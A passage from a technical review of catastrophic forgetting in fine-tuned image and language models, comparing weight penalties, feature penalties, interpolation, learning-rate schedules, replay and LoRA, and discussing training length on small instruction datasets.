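In the table, label smoothing, which trains toward slightly less certain labels and does not use $w_0$, did a little better than L2-SP. So at least part of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning may come from reducing overfitting in general rather than from staying near $w_0$. With a smaller network, EfficientNetB0, however, label smoothing was much less effective, scoring 56.1% on Aircraft against 69.3% for L2-SP.

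Gouk and his co-authors did not measure forgetting or include a tuned stopping time in their comparison. Very loose distance limits reduced accuracy on the pet dataset only slightly, which they again attributed to early stopping.

### Runs that drift away and come back

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) tracked penalized runs from start to finish. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on ten tasks ranging from satellite pictures to house numbers. To measure forgetting, they used a linear probe, which meant freezing the tuned network, training a new linear classifier on its features for another task, and comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on the original network. This is more lenient than reusing an old output layer, because it tests only whether the features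 still contain the information the task needs.

Under L2-SP, the weights first moved away from $w_0$ and then came part of the way back, while under all the other existing methods in the study they kept moving away. The features moved the same way as the weights. Accuracy on other tasks fell early in the L2-SP runs and later recovered. When the researchers had fitted the output layer before tuning the whole network, accuracy often returned almost to its starting level.

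This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a penalty changes the path of training. Stopping an ordinary run sooner usually reduces forgetting, but stopping one of these L2-SP runs in the middle could have caused more forgetting than letting it finish.

The quadratic model does not predict the return, because with small steps a penalized run in that model moves steadily toward its final position in every direction. In the CLIP runs, the pull of the data probably weakened as the model fit its examples, which let the penalty draw the weights back. The falling learning rate may also have helped by reducing noise in the updates.

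With the output layer fitted first, L2-SP scored lower than unpenalized fine-tuning on nine of the ten new tasks. On the tenth, the texture dataset, which had only 1,880 training images, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 74.6%, consistent with the larger gains that Li and colleagues found on smaller datasets. When the researchers fine-tuned nine different pretrained models on ImageNet, L2-SP reduced forgetting every time but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 to 3.2 points.

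Mukhoti and colleagues then penalized changes in the features instead. Their method, LDIFS, minimizes

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\Phi_w(x_i)-\Phi_{w_0}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\Phi_w(x_i)$ collects the network's internal features for training image $x_i$ at five depths. Features from the last layer alone did not work nearly as well. Averaged over the ten tasks, with the output layer fitted first in every case, the results were:

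| Method | New-task accuracy | Change on other tasks, points |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.6% | −2.6 |
| L2-SP | 90.7% | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 91.7% | +0.9 |

An early checkpoint of the unpenalized run might show the same tradeoff as L2-SP, with less learning and less forgetting. It is less likely to match LDIFS, which lost no new-task accuracy on average. With LDIFS, the weights moved further from their pretrained values than with L2-SP, but the features stayed closer to the originals. This is evidence for measuring distance in the model's behavior rather than in its weights.

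The LDIFS penalty used only images from the new task, but features for other kinds of images also stayed close to their original values. A penalty on new-task inputs can evidently protect old abilities without blocking the new one, at least when it applies to internal features and the output layer can change.

The advantage grew when the model learned several tasks in turn. The model trained on house numbers, then small photographs, then aerial scenes. By the end, it had lost 6.5 points on house numbers without a penalty, 4.5 with L2-SP and 0.4 with LDIFS.

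Weight decay is not a serious confound in these runs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 0.2%. The wide spacing between checkpoints is a bigger limitation. The researchers evaluated the models after every 20% of training, so the first evaluation on MNIST came after about 940 steps. Their curves would not show a good stopping time before that.

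### Moving back after training

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, left the training run alone and moved the weights back afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes as usual to reach weights $w_1$ and then takes a point on the straight line to the start:

$$w(c) = (1-c)\,w_0 + c\,w_1$$

Training rarely follows a straight line, so early stopping would never produce most of these weights. The developer can also try many values of $c$ without retraining.

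They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five altered versions of the dataset, including sketches and objects in unusual settings. The original model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on the altered versions. Fine-tuning raised the ImageNet score to 86.2% but lowered the average on the altered versions to 68.6%. The model halfway between the two, at $c=0.5$, scored 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either model on both measures.

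The same study comes closest to the fair comparison described above. Using a smaller CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the strength of an L2-SP penalty, and plotted all the results on the same axes. No setting matched the best curve from interpolation. The only other method that matched it was a running average of the weights during training. Interpolation also did better than the models taken from various points during fine-tuning.

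So neither early stopping nor L2-SP gave the best available tradeoff, but the experiment was designed to test interpolation, not to rank the other two methods. The altered datasets also contain the same kinds of objects as ImageNet, so accuracy on them is weak evidence about unrelated abilities. As in the tool-use runs of Joshi and colleagues, the learning rate had effects that accuracy on the new task did not show. Two runs of ten epochs, at rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003, differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the altered datasets.

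The success of interpolation is hard to explain with the quadratic model. In the earlier example, moving halfway back toward the pretrained weights from the 2,000-step run gives a forgetting of 0.95 and a new-task loss 0.127 above its minimum. Stopping after 20 steps gives 0.04 and 0.012. Interpolation does worse because it shrinks the weight changes by the same proportion in every direction, including those the new task needs most.

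The gain must come from something outside that model. It may come from reducing noise, since moving halfway back also halves any random error that training left in the weights. The good result from a running average is consistent with this. Wortsman and colleagues offer another explanation, based on experiments in which they tuned only the output layer. In that case, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, and the more confident model usually determines the prediction. The original model was more confident on the altered images, and the tuned one was more confident on ImageNet.

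Interpolation works only if the models between the two endpoints also perform well. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts typically gives accuracy no better than chance. With the fine-tuning method of *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), a middle value of $c$ was no longer close to the best, perhaps because the fine-tuned weights had left the low-loss region around the pretrained ones. A short run is less likely to leave that region, so early stopping and interpolation may work well together.

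Mukhoti and colleagues combined interpolation with penalties on three of their tasks, and interpolation reduced forgetting under every method. After training on house numbers, it improved the average change on other tasks from −9.2 to −4.1 points without a penalty, from −2.1 to −0.2 with L2-SP, and from −0.2 to +0.3 with LDIFS. Interpolation alone left more forgetting than either penalty alone. They chose $c$ for the best validation accuracy on the new task, and a developer willing to give up some of that accuracy could have moved the weights closer to the pretrained ones.

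### Changing the examples or the starting model

Some newer methods reduce forgetting without limiting distance from the pretrained weights. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) multiplies the loss on each training example by $\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\ell_i$ is the pretrained model's loss on that example and $\tau$ is the median of these losses. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice that loss gets 0.14, so examples that would require large changes to the model have less influence on training. For a ResNet-50 network fine-tuned on six image datasets, average accuracy over old and new data was about 17% higher than with standard fine-tuning. Adding the weighting to existing methods for reducing forgetting also improved their results. The weighting might also help when labels come from a weak supervisor, because a wrong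 label will often have a high loss under a strong pretrained model, but it would also reduce the influence of difficult examples with correct labels.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes the starting point, using a pretraining method that favors weights whose loss rises little when they are perturbed. Language models pretrained this way had a pretraining loss similar to or slightly worse than that of models trained with AdamW, but they forgot less when fine-tuned to the same performance. In the quadratic estimate of forgetting, the method lowers the curvatures $\kappa_i$, so a given movement away from $w_0$ causes less forgetting.

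## Experiments on forgetting in language models

Fine-tuning can ruin one ability of a language model and leave others almost intact. In one example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the tuned model stopped following instructions about the format of its answers. On average, SFT lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points. Other researchers have found losses of only a few points in widely used models. The results differ partly because the researchers measure forgetting and set the learning rate differently.

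### Lost answers, lucky guesses and changed formats

A benchmark average hides some forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They tested almost 30 published models, each alongside its starting checkpoint, on 12 benchmarks and counted the answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

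Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so some of these changes are luck. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, it gets a fraction $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by guessing. The researchers subtract the following from the raw share of lost answers:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

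If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, and no answer goes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10% and the correction removes 2 points, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but that does not follow from its formula.)

The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a question the model guessed correctly the first time is no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly the second time, but the model will often have to guess again. For example, suppose an unchanged model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest afresh on each test. If its accuracy is 70% both times, 7.5% of its answers go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 3 points of this, so the model appears to have forgotten 4.5% of the answers.

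Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes the error smaller. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. It lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%, which roughly indicates how much change to expect from noise alone. The table gives the corrected figures for some of the other models, as percentages of all questions.

| Further training | Model | Answers lost | Answers gained |
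|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mathematical reasoning, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

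Most of these models gained about as many answers as they lost, or more. The large losses came mainly from narrow training data, and even those may overstate how much knowledge disappeared. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could not easily find them. Others replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. The code models from continued pretraining seemed to forget a lot with a plain chat prompt, but much less with one that included a few worked examples. In those cases the model still had the answer and could give it without further training.

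Fine-tuning can also shorten a model's responses. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts about invented authors. Afterward, its answers on the instruction-following test IFEval averaged 572 characters, down from 1,721, and its score fell by 9.4 points. A model that has learned to answer briefly will fail many detailed instructions even if it still understands them.

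Harmon and colleagues surveyed models that people actually use, but those models differ in data, learning rate and length of training all at once. The models trained for reasoning on small datasets forgot little, which fits the idea that models forget less in short runs but can't establish it.

### Larger models and longer pretraining

In the survey, larger models generally forgot less. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Instruct models on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 14.4 for 3 billion, 17.1 for 7 billion and 20.9 for 14 billion. After training, the largest model scored slightly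 lower than the smallest had before training.

Earlier studies also disagreed about how model size affects forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger pretrained networks forgot less, but their models had at most about 100 million parameters. Yun Luo and colleagues later found that forgetting increased with size among language models of one to seven billion parameters.

The learning rate may explain part of the conflict. Riemer and colleagues chose a rate of 0.0001 from preliminary runs with the three-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. Developers usually tune the settings for each model they release. If larger models need smaller steps, a fixed rate would make them forget more than necessary.

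Measured forgetting also depends on the test. In Harmon and colleagues' survey, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on LIMO, a reasoning dataset, lost only 2.6% of answers and gained 6.2%. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on LIMO got worse in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. The decline was about 12% in engineering but only 0.1% in business, so the same run could look harmful or harmless depending on the subject tested.

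Longer pretraining can also make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took several published checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning it was worse, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on several reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. It then did only as well as a checkpoint pretrained on half as much data. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such reversal at up to 3 trillion tokens.

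To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with longer pretraining, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. In the notation of the quadratic estimate, if pretraining on $N$ tokens gives a loss $L_0(N)$ and a typical curvature $\kappa(N)$, then after fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $d$, the pretraining loss is about

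$$L_0(N) + \frac{1}{2}\,\kappa(N)\,d^2$$

More pretraining lowers the first term and raises the second. The second matters more when $d$ is large, so extra pretraining should become harmful sooner when the weights move farther, as the researchers observed. The formula also suggests that a step budget that was safe for an older model may not be safe for its successor. If the curvature doubles, the weights can move only about 71% as far for the same forgetting.

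Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the growing fragility to developers lowering the learning rate near the end of pretraining. A high rate keeps the model out of regions where the loss is very steep, which it can enter once the rate falls. The researchers estimated this steepness, or sharpness, by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers held the rate constant and then cut it, sharpness stayed flat until the cut and then rose quickly. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more at that point.

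The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues note that a causal test would require repeating part of pretraining with a different learning rate schedule. A lower final learning rate cannot fully explain the fragility of Springer and colleagues' small models, because those trained on more data were more fragile even though all of them ended pretraining at a rate of zero. The schedule could still play a part, since longer runs spend more steps at low rates.

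### Taking smaller steps or fewer of them

A developer can reduce forgetting by ending a run sooner or lowering the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, recommend trying a lower rate first. They found that lowering the rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability in specialized fine-tuning while keeping comparable performance on the new task. Neither a lower rate nor any other method they tried, including an L2 penalty, LoRA and model averaging, always removed the loss completely.

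Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, each at several constant learning rates after a short warm-up, until the models overfit. For checkpoints throughout each run, they plotted the training loss against the average score on six general tasks. At the same training loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lower average scores on these tasks.

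This is close to the fair comparison of frontiers described earlier, with the learning rate in place of a penalty. Stopping a high-rate run sooner gives another point on the same curve, which lies below the low-rate curve, so it doesn't achieve the tradeoff that the low rate does. One weakness is that the horizontal axis shows training loss rather than performance on new examples. A model can reach a low training loss by memorizing its data without getting better at the task.

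Much of the difference appeared near the start. The researchers measured the angle between the main directions of the original and tuned models' internal activations, which is zero if those directions have not changed. The angle grew fastest in the first steps, and higher learning rates already produced larger angles then, although the training losses were still similar. Within the first 100 steps, lengthening a step increased the angle roughly in proportion, while each further increase lowered the loss by less.

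In the quadratic example with a steep and a flat direction, two runs can reach a similar loss but forget very different amounts. The steep direction has curvature 1, so training becomes unstable at a learning rate of 2. At a rate of 0.1, each step leaves nine tenths of the distance to the minimum. At a rate of 1.9, each step overshoots the minimum and lands nine tenths as far away on the other side. After 20 steps, both runs are at the same point along the steep direction. The table uses the pretraining curvatures that made early stopping look good in the earlier example, 0.1 along the steep direction and 10 along the flat one.

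| Learning rate | Steps | New-task loss above minimum | Flat direction covered | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.066 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 0.064 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.012 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 0.010 | 32% | 0.55 |

Most of the fast run's movement along the steep direction cancels out because it bounces back and forth. Meanwhile, it moves steadily along the flat direction, where the old abilities are easily damaged. Stopping after 10 steps instead of 20 reduces the forgetting, but the fast run is still worse than the slow one. Rofin and colleagues say that models with the same training loss have moved equally far with respect to the new task, but in this example their weights have not moved equally far.

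The example also shows that the same learning rate is closer to the unstable range for a sharp model than for a flat one. In Rofin and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning a later, sharper checkpoint at a fixed rate had much the same effect as raising the rate. They advise using the smallest rate that still gives acceptable results on the new task. A smaller rate may need more steps, so protecting old abilities this way can take more computing time.

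### A bound on forgetting at each step

Prashant and colleagues derived a limit on how much one training step can raise the old-task loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the current batch of new data, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The proof first bounds how much the log-probability of an old answer can change when the weights move a short distance. In plain gradient descent, that distance is $\eta$ times the length of the gradient. The gradient of the usual training loss depends on the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits this gap to a multiple of $\sqrt{L}$.

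Early steps, when the loss is high, therefore contribute most to the bound. If the loss falls exponentially from 4 to 0.04 over 1,000 steps at a fixed learning rate, the first half of the run accounts for 76% of the sum of $\eta\sqrt{L}$. Stopping halfway lowers that part of the bound by only 24% and leaves the new-task loss at ten times its final value.

If the loss falls along the same curve, halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps leaves this leading term unchanged, because each step contributes half as much. Only the second term shrinks, by half. So the bound explains why forgetting may begin early, but most of the advantage of a low learning rate must come from effects that the leading term leaves out, such as overshooting.

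The researchers used the bound to design a schedule called FINCH, which sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, up to a maximum, so training starts with small steps and takes larger ones as the loss falls. They tested it on invented facts, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining data. Each run lasted up to five epochs, and they kept the checkpoint with the best validation result on the new task. The table gives Qwen3-4B's score on the new task, followed by its average change in points on four general benchmarks. For Galician, the new-task score is how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the original, which is assigned a score of 50%.

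| Method | New facts | Chemistry | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5%, −9.6 | 62.5%, −10.9 | 89.0%, −14.3 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8%, −1.5 | 56.7%, +0.6 | 77.5%, −0.7 |
| L2 penalty toward start | 83.5%, −5.4 | 57.5%, −11.0 | 92.0%, −18.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3%, −7.4 | 51.7%, −2.1 | 90.5%, −13.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3%, +0.1 | 65.0%, −1.6 | 90.0%, −2.4 |

The researchers chose the checkpoint in the ordinary SFT row on validation data, which is classical early stopping, but this did not prevent the forgetting. Over these three tasks and the same three with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary SFT lost 61.9 points in total and FINCH lost 3.9. The table does not include earlier SFT checkpoints with lower new-task scores, so it does not show whether one of them would have matched the low-rate run.

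The low-rate results are less favorable than those of Lin and colleagues. Prashant and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the model knew little about, which may require larger changes to the weights. They also picked the highest rate that kept average forgetting on validation benchmarks below two points, and trained at that rate for at most five epochs. Some of those runs may have been too short for the model to learn the task.

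FINCH's theory does not fully explain its results. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, the learning rate changes only how fast the weights move along a path, so any improvement in the tradeoff must come from larger steps, random batches or the optimizer. The experiments used AdamW, which largely divides out the length of the gradient. The step length in the proof depends on that gradient, so the proof does not directly justify using the square root of the loss with AdamW. A simpler explanation is that FINCH takes small steps at the start, when Rofin and colleagues saw the fastest internal change.

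A test with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, fits this view of Adam. Reducing the maximum length from 1 to 0.01 barely changed the result for new facts, where forgetting fell from 9.6 points to 8.3. Much stronger clipping reduced forgetting further but also prevented much of the learning.

### Penalties on the weights and recovery during training

In these experiments, the L2 penalty reduced forgetting on the new-facts task from 9.6 to 5.4 points for Qwen at the same accuracy, and from 9.0 to 6.4 points for Llama at half a point less accuracy. On the other tasks it reduced forgetting little or not at all, although the penalized Llama model scored five points higher in chemistry.

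This is a weak test of penalties because the researchers used a single strength, 0.001, which may have been too small. For a weight that has moved by 0.0001, this penalty adds about 0.0000001 to the gradient. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over four billion weights is about 0.000016 per weight, more than a hundred times as much. The researchers also compared only the best new-task checkpoint of each method, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty beats an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized run.

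A related method, anchored weight decay, applies the pull directly to the weights and not through the loss. After each update it moves them back by a fixed fraction $\rho$ of their distance from $w_0$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \rho\,(w-w_0)$$

Applying the pull directly to the weights matters with Adam, which rescales any pull that enters through the gradient. It also suits evolution strategies, where random changes accumulate in the weights. If each step adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a weight, the variance after $t$ steps is $t\sigma^2$ without the pull, but levels off at about $\sigma^2/(2\rho)$ with it. For $\rho=0.01$, that limit is about $50\sigma^2$, the variance that 50 steps would produce without the pull. Stopping after 50 steps would limit the noise equally well but would also end the learning.

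The same pull could restore lost performance while training continues. With $\rho=0.01$, a displacement that the new task does not maintain halves about every 69 steps. This resembles the CLIP runs of Mukhoti and colleagues, in which accuracy on other tasks fell and then recovered under L2-SP. But the pull also limits useful changes, so the anchored run would show an advantage only if it kept more old performance than the unanchored run's checkpoints do at the same new-task score.

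### Replay and a penalty on predictions

Replay mixes old training examples into the new data. In the quadratic approximation, this works like a penalty on changing the weights that is stronger in directions that matter more for the old data. Elastic weight consolidation is designed to approximate this penalty without keeping the old data.

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have its original training data. Riemer and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as a substitute. They combined it with a reverse KL penalty, with the tuned model as the first argument, computed on the new task's prompts. All runs used LoRA. The table gives averages over the four model sizes and five writing tasks. The gain is in points of BERTScore, which measures how similar a response is to a reference answer.

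| Method | Points lost on old benchmarks | Points gained on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay, one old example per new one | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Same replay, KL strength 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Same replay, KL strength 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The weakest penalty improved on the unprotected run in both columns. Stronger penalties nearly eliminated forgetting but also reduced new learning, as expected when the penalty is applied on the new task's prompts. Replay with a weak penalty led to less than a fifth as much forgetting as the unprotected run and slightly more new learning.

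In the replay runs, the choice of training data evidently affected forgetting more than the number of steps did. Replay adds old examples to the dataset, so with the same batch size the replay run takes twice as many steps, but it forgot only about a third as much as the run without replay. With three old examples per new one, the run was four times as long and lost 4.6 points.

Riemer and colleagues evaluated only finished models, so their results do not establish that either method beats early stopping. An epoch without replay was 125 steps, and a checkpoint from partway through might have kept most of the small gain on the new tasks with much less forgetting. To match the run with a KL penalty of 0.01, that checkpoint would have to gain 1.8 points on the new tasks and lose only 1.2 to forgetting. The comparison is also uncertain because they used a single learning rate, and a lower one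 might have helped the unprotected runs most.

### Low-rank adaptation and interpolation

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of $B$ and the height of $A$, and $a$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The low rank restricts the kind of change LoRA can make to the matrix, but not the size of that change. The product $BA$ can alter every entry of $W$, and nothing in the formula keeps $BA$ close to zero.

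In Riemer and colleagues' runs, the added matrices were less than half a percent of the size of the model, yet the model still lost 15.4 points in unprotected training. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in all six of Prashant and colleagues' comparisons, but in four of them it also scored lower on the new task. With Llama in Galician, both methods reached 97.0% on the new task, and LoRA lost 6.1 points on the old ones while full fine-tuning lost 8.5. These researchers also did not compare LoRA with earlier checkpoints of full fine-tuning. Their run at a low learning rate is a partial substitute. For Qwen in chemistry, it beat LoRA on both measures, with 56.7% against 51.7% on the new task and no average loss on the old ones.

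Interpolating between the original and tuned weights worked well for image models but has been unreliable for language models. When Prashant and colleagues used the halfway point after teaching models new facts, average forgetting rose from 9.6 to 15.7 points for Qwen and from 9.0 to 20.2 for Llama. Harmon and colleagues saw small gains when they merged one reasoning model, OpenThinker-7B, with its starting checkpoint. When they did the same with the later OpenThinker3-7B, the merged model often repeated words and never gave a final answer. They suspect that training had moved the weights too far for interpolation to work.

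## Experiments with small instruction datasets

Several well-known experiments found that longer runs gave better answers, although the risk of overfitting is high when the training set has only a few thousand examples. That risk is the usual reason for stopping after a few epochs.

### Overfitting and overconfidence

A model with billions of weights can learn to reproduce a few thousand responses almost word for word if it is trained on them enough times. Its training loss approaches zero, while its loss on held-out responses falls at first and later rises. The classical rule is to stop training when the held-out loss starts to rise.

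The validation loss depends on how much probability the model gives to one particular reference response, so it can rise while the model's answers stay the same. Suppose that at each of ten held-out tokens the model considers three candidates. At eight of them its first choice is the reference token, and at the other two the reference token is its second choice. Early in training, the three candidates have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After many epochs they have 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with the same first choices. The average loss goes from

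$$-0.8\log 0.7 - 0.2\log 0.2 \approx 0.61 \quad\text{to}\quad -0.8\log 0.98 - 0.2\log 0.01 \approx 0.94$$

The loss has risen by half, but the model still outputs the same tokens when it always uses the most probable one. When it samples at random, it outputs the reference token 79% of the time, up from 60%.

Overconfidence matters more when the model gets several tries. When the first choice of token is wrong, the early model would have a 0.89 probability of picking the reference token at least once in ten samples, compared with 0.10 for the later model.

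### BERT needed more steps

Much of the early evidence about short runs comes from BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers usually fine-tuned for three epochs. On small datasets, runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different results, and some models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced most of this instability to optimization problems. In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers nearly vanished and the training loss hardly changed.

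Part of the trouble was a version of Adam that omitted the correction for starting its running averages at zero. At the usual settings, the tenth step without this correction is about 6.5 times as large as it should be, although learning-rate warm-up offsets some of this. Mosbach et al. restored the correction, kept the peak learning rate at 0.00002 and trained for 20 epochs. The table gives the mean over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

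| Task (training examples) | Default, 3 epochs | Corrected, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, entailment (2,491) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC, paraphrases (3,669) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA, grammaticality (8,551) | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The longer runs had almost seven times the step budget. On RTE, held-out accuracy did not fall even when the training loss reached 0.00001.

The researchers cut three datasets to 1,000 examples to separate the effect of the number of training steps from that of the amount of data. Many more runs failed when they trained for three epochs. When they instead trained for as many steps as on the full data, the results were almost as stable as before, though accuracy was lower because the model had less data to learn from.

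*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that longer training helped even with the corrected optimizer. On 1,000 examples of MNLI, another entailment task, three epochs take only 96 steps. Choosing a training length between 200 and 3,200 steps raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5%. Longer training did not help on the full MRPC and CoLA datasets.

They also tested weight decay toward the pretrained weights, a method closely related to L2-SP, and found no noticeable benefit. On RTE the score was 69.6% with the penalty and 69.5% without it. Earlier work that reported a gain had used the uncorrected optimizer, so the penalty may have been compensating for oversized early steps. The penalized runs all lasted three epochs, which gave the weights little time to drift.

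Resetting some of the top layers to random values before fine-tuning helped more. With three epochs on the small MNLI set, it raised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4%. The pretrained weights were a poor starting point for those layers, so keeping the model near them would have been counterproductive. This is less likely to apply to a modern assistant, which has to keep most of what it learned in pretraining. A BERT classifier performs one narrow task and no longer needs its original ability to fill in missing words.

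### InstructGPT and LIMA

The first training stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, was SFT on example responses written by hired labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch. The developers still trained for 16 epochs, because further training improved both human ratings and the score from a reward model trained to predict them. They selected the final SFT model by that score instead of validation loss. This form of checkpoint selection can also go wrong, because errors in the reward model can let the score rise during training without the responses improving.

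In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. They found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, did not correlate with the quality of the generated answers, so they picked checkpoints by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. People judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and generally preferred them to answers from a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

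Ten epochs of LIMA's training, with batches of 32, took only about 313 steps. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell throughout, so the step budget by then was about 0.002, less than a tenth of the budget in Mosbach and colleagues' longer RTE runs. Although the data was repeated many times, the weights still had little opportunity to move far from their pretrained values.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) supports the older advice with experiments on Qwen and Llama models, trained on four datasets from business customers. Validation loss began to rise after about two epochs. Further epochs did not improve the judged quality of the answers and weakened general instruction following. Adding new examples lowered the loss but did not raise the useful number of epochs beyond about two.

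Within a given combination of model, dataset and recipe, lower validation loss correlated with higher judged quality (rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88). The data may explain why the loss was more informative here than for LIMA. An automated process refined every training response until it passed the task's evaluation, and the researchers judged the models by the same criterion. Being close to a reference response was therefore nearly the same as giving a good answer. LIMA's prompts ranged from travel plans to fiction, and a good answer to such prompts may share few words with the reference.

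Epoch counts are also hard to compare because dataset and batch sizes differ. One pass over 5,000 examples in batches of 16, one of the sizes O'Neill and colleagues used, takes as many steps as ten passes over LIMA's 1,000 examples in batches of 32.

### Repeating a small set of reasoning examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for many epochs in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on long chains of thought, which are responses that include the reasoning before the answer. Every run in their main comparison had 51,200 updates, either from one pass over 51,200 examples or from repeated passes over fewer. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

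| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
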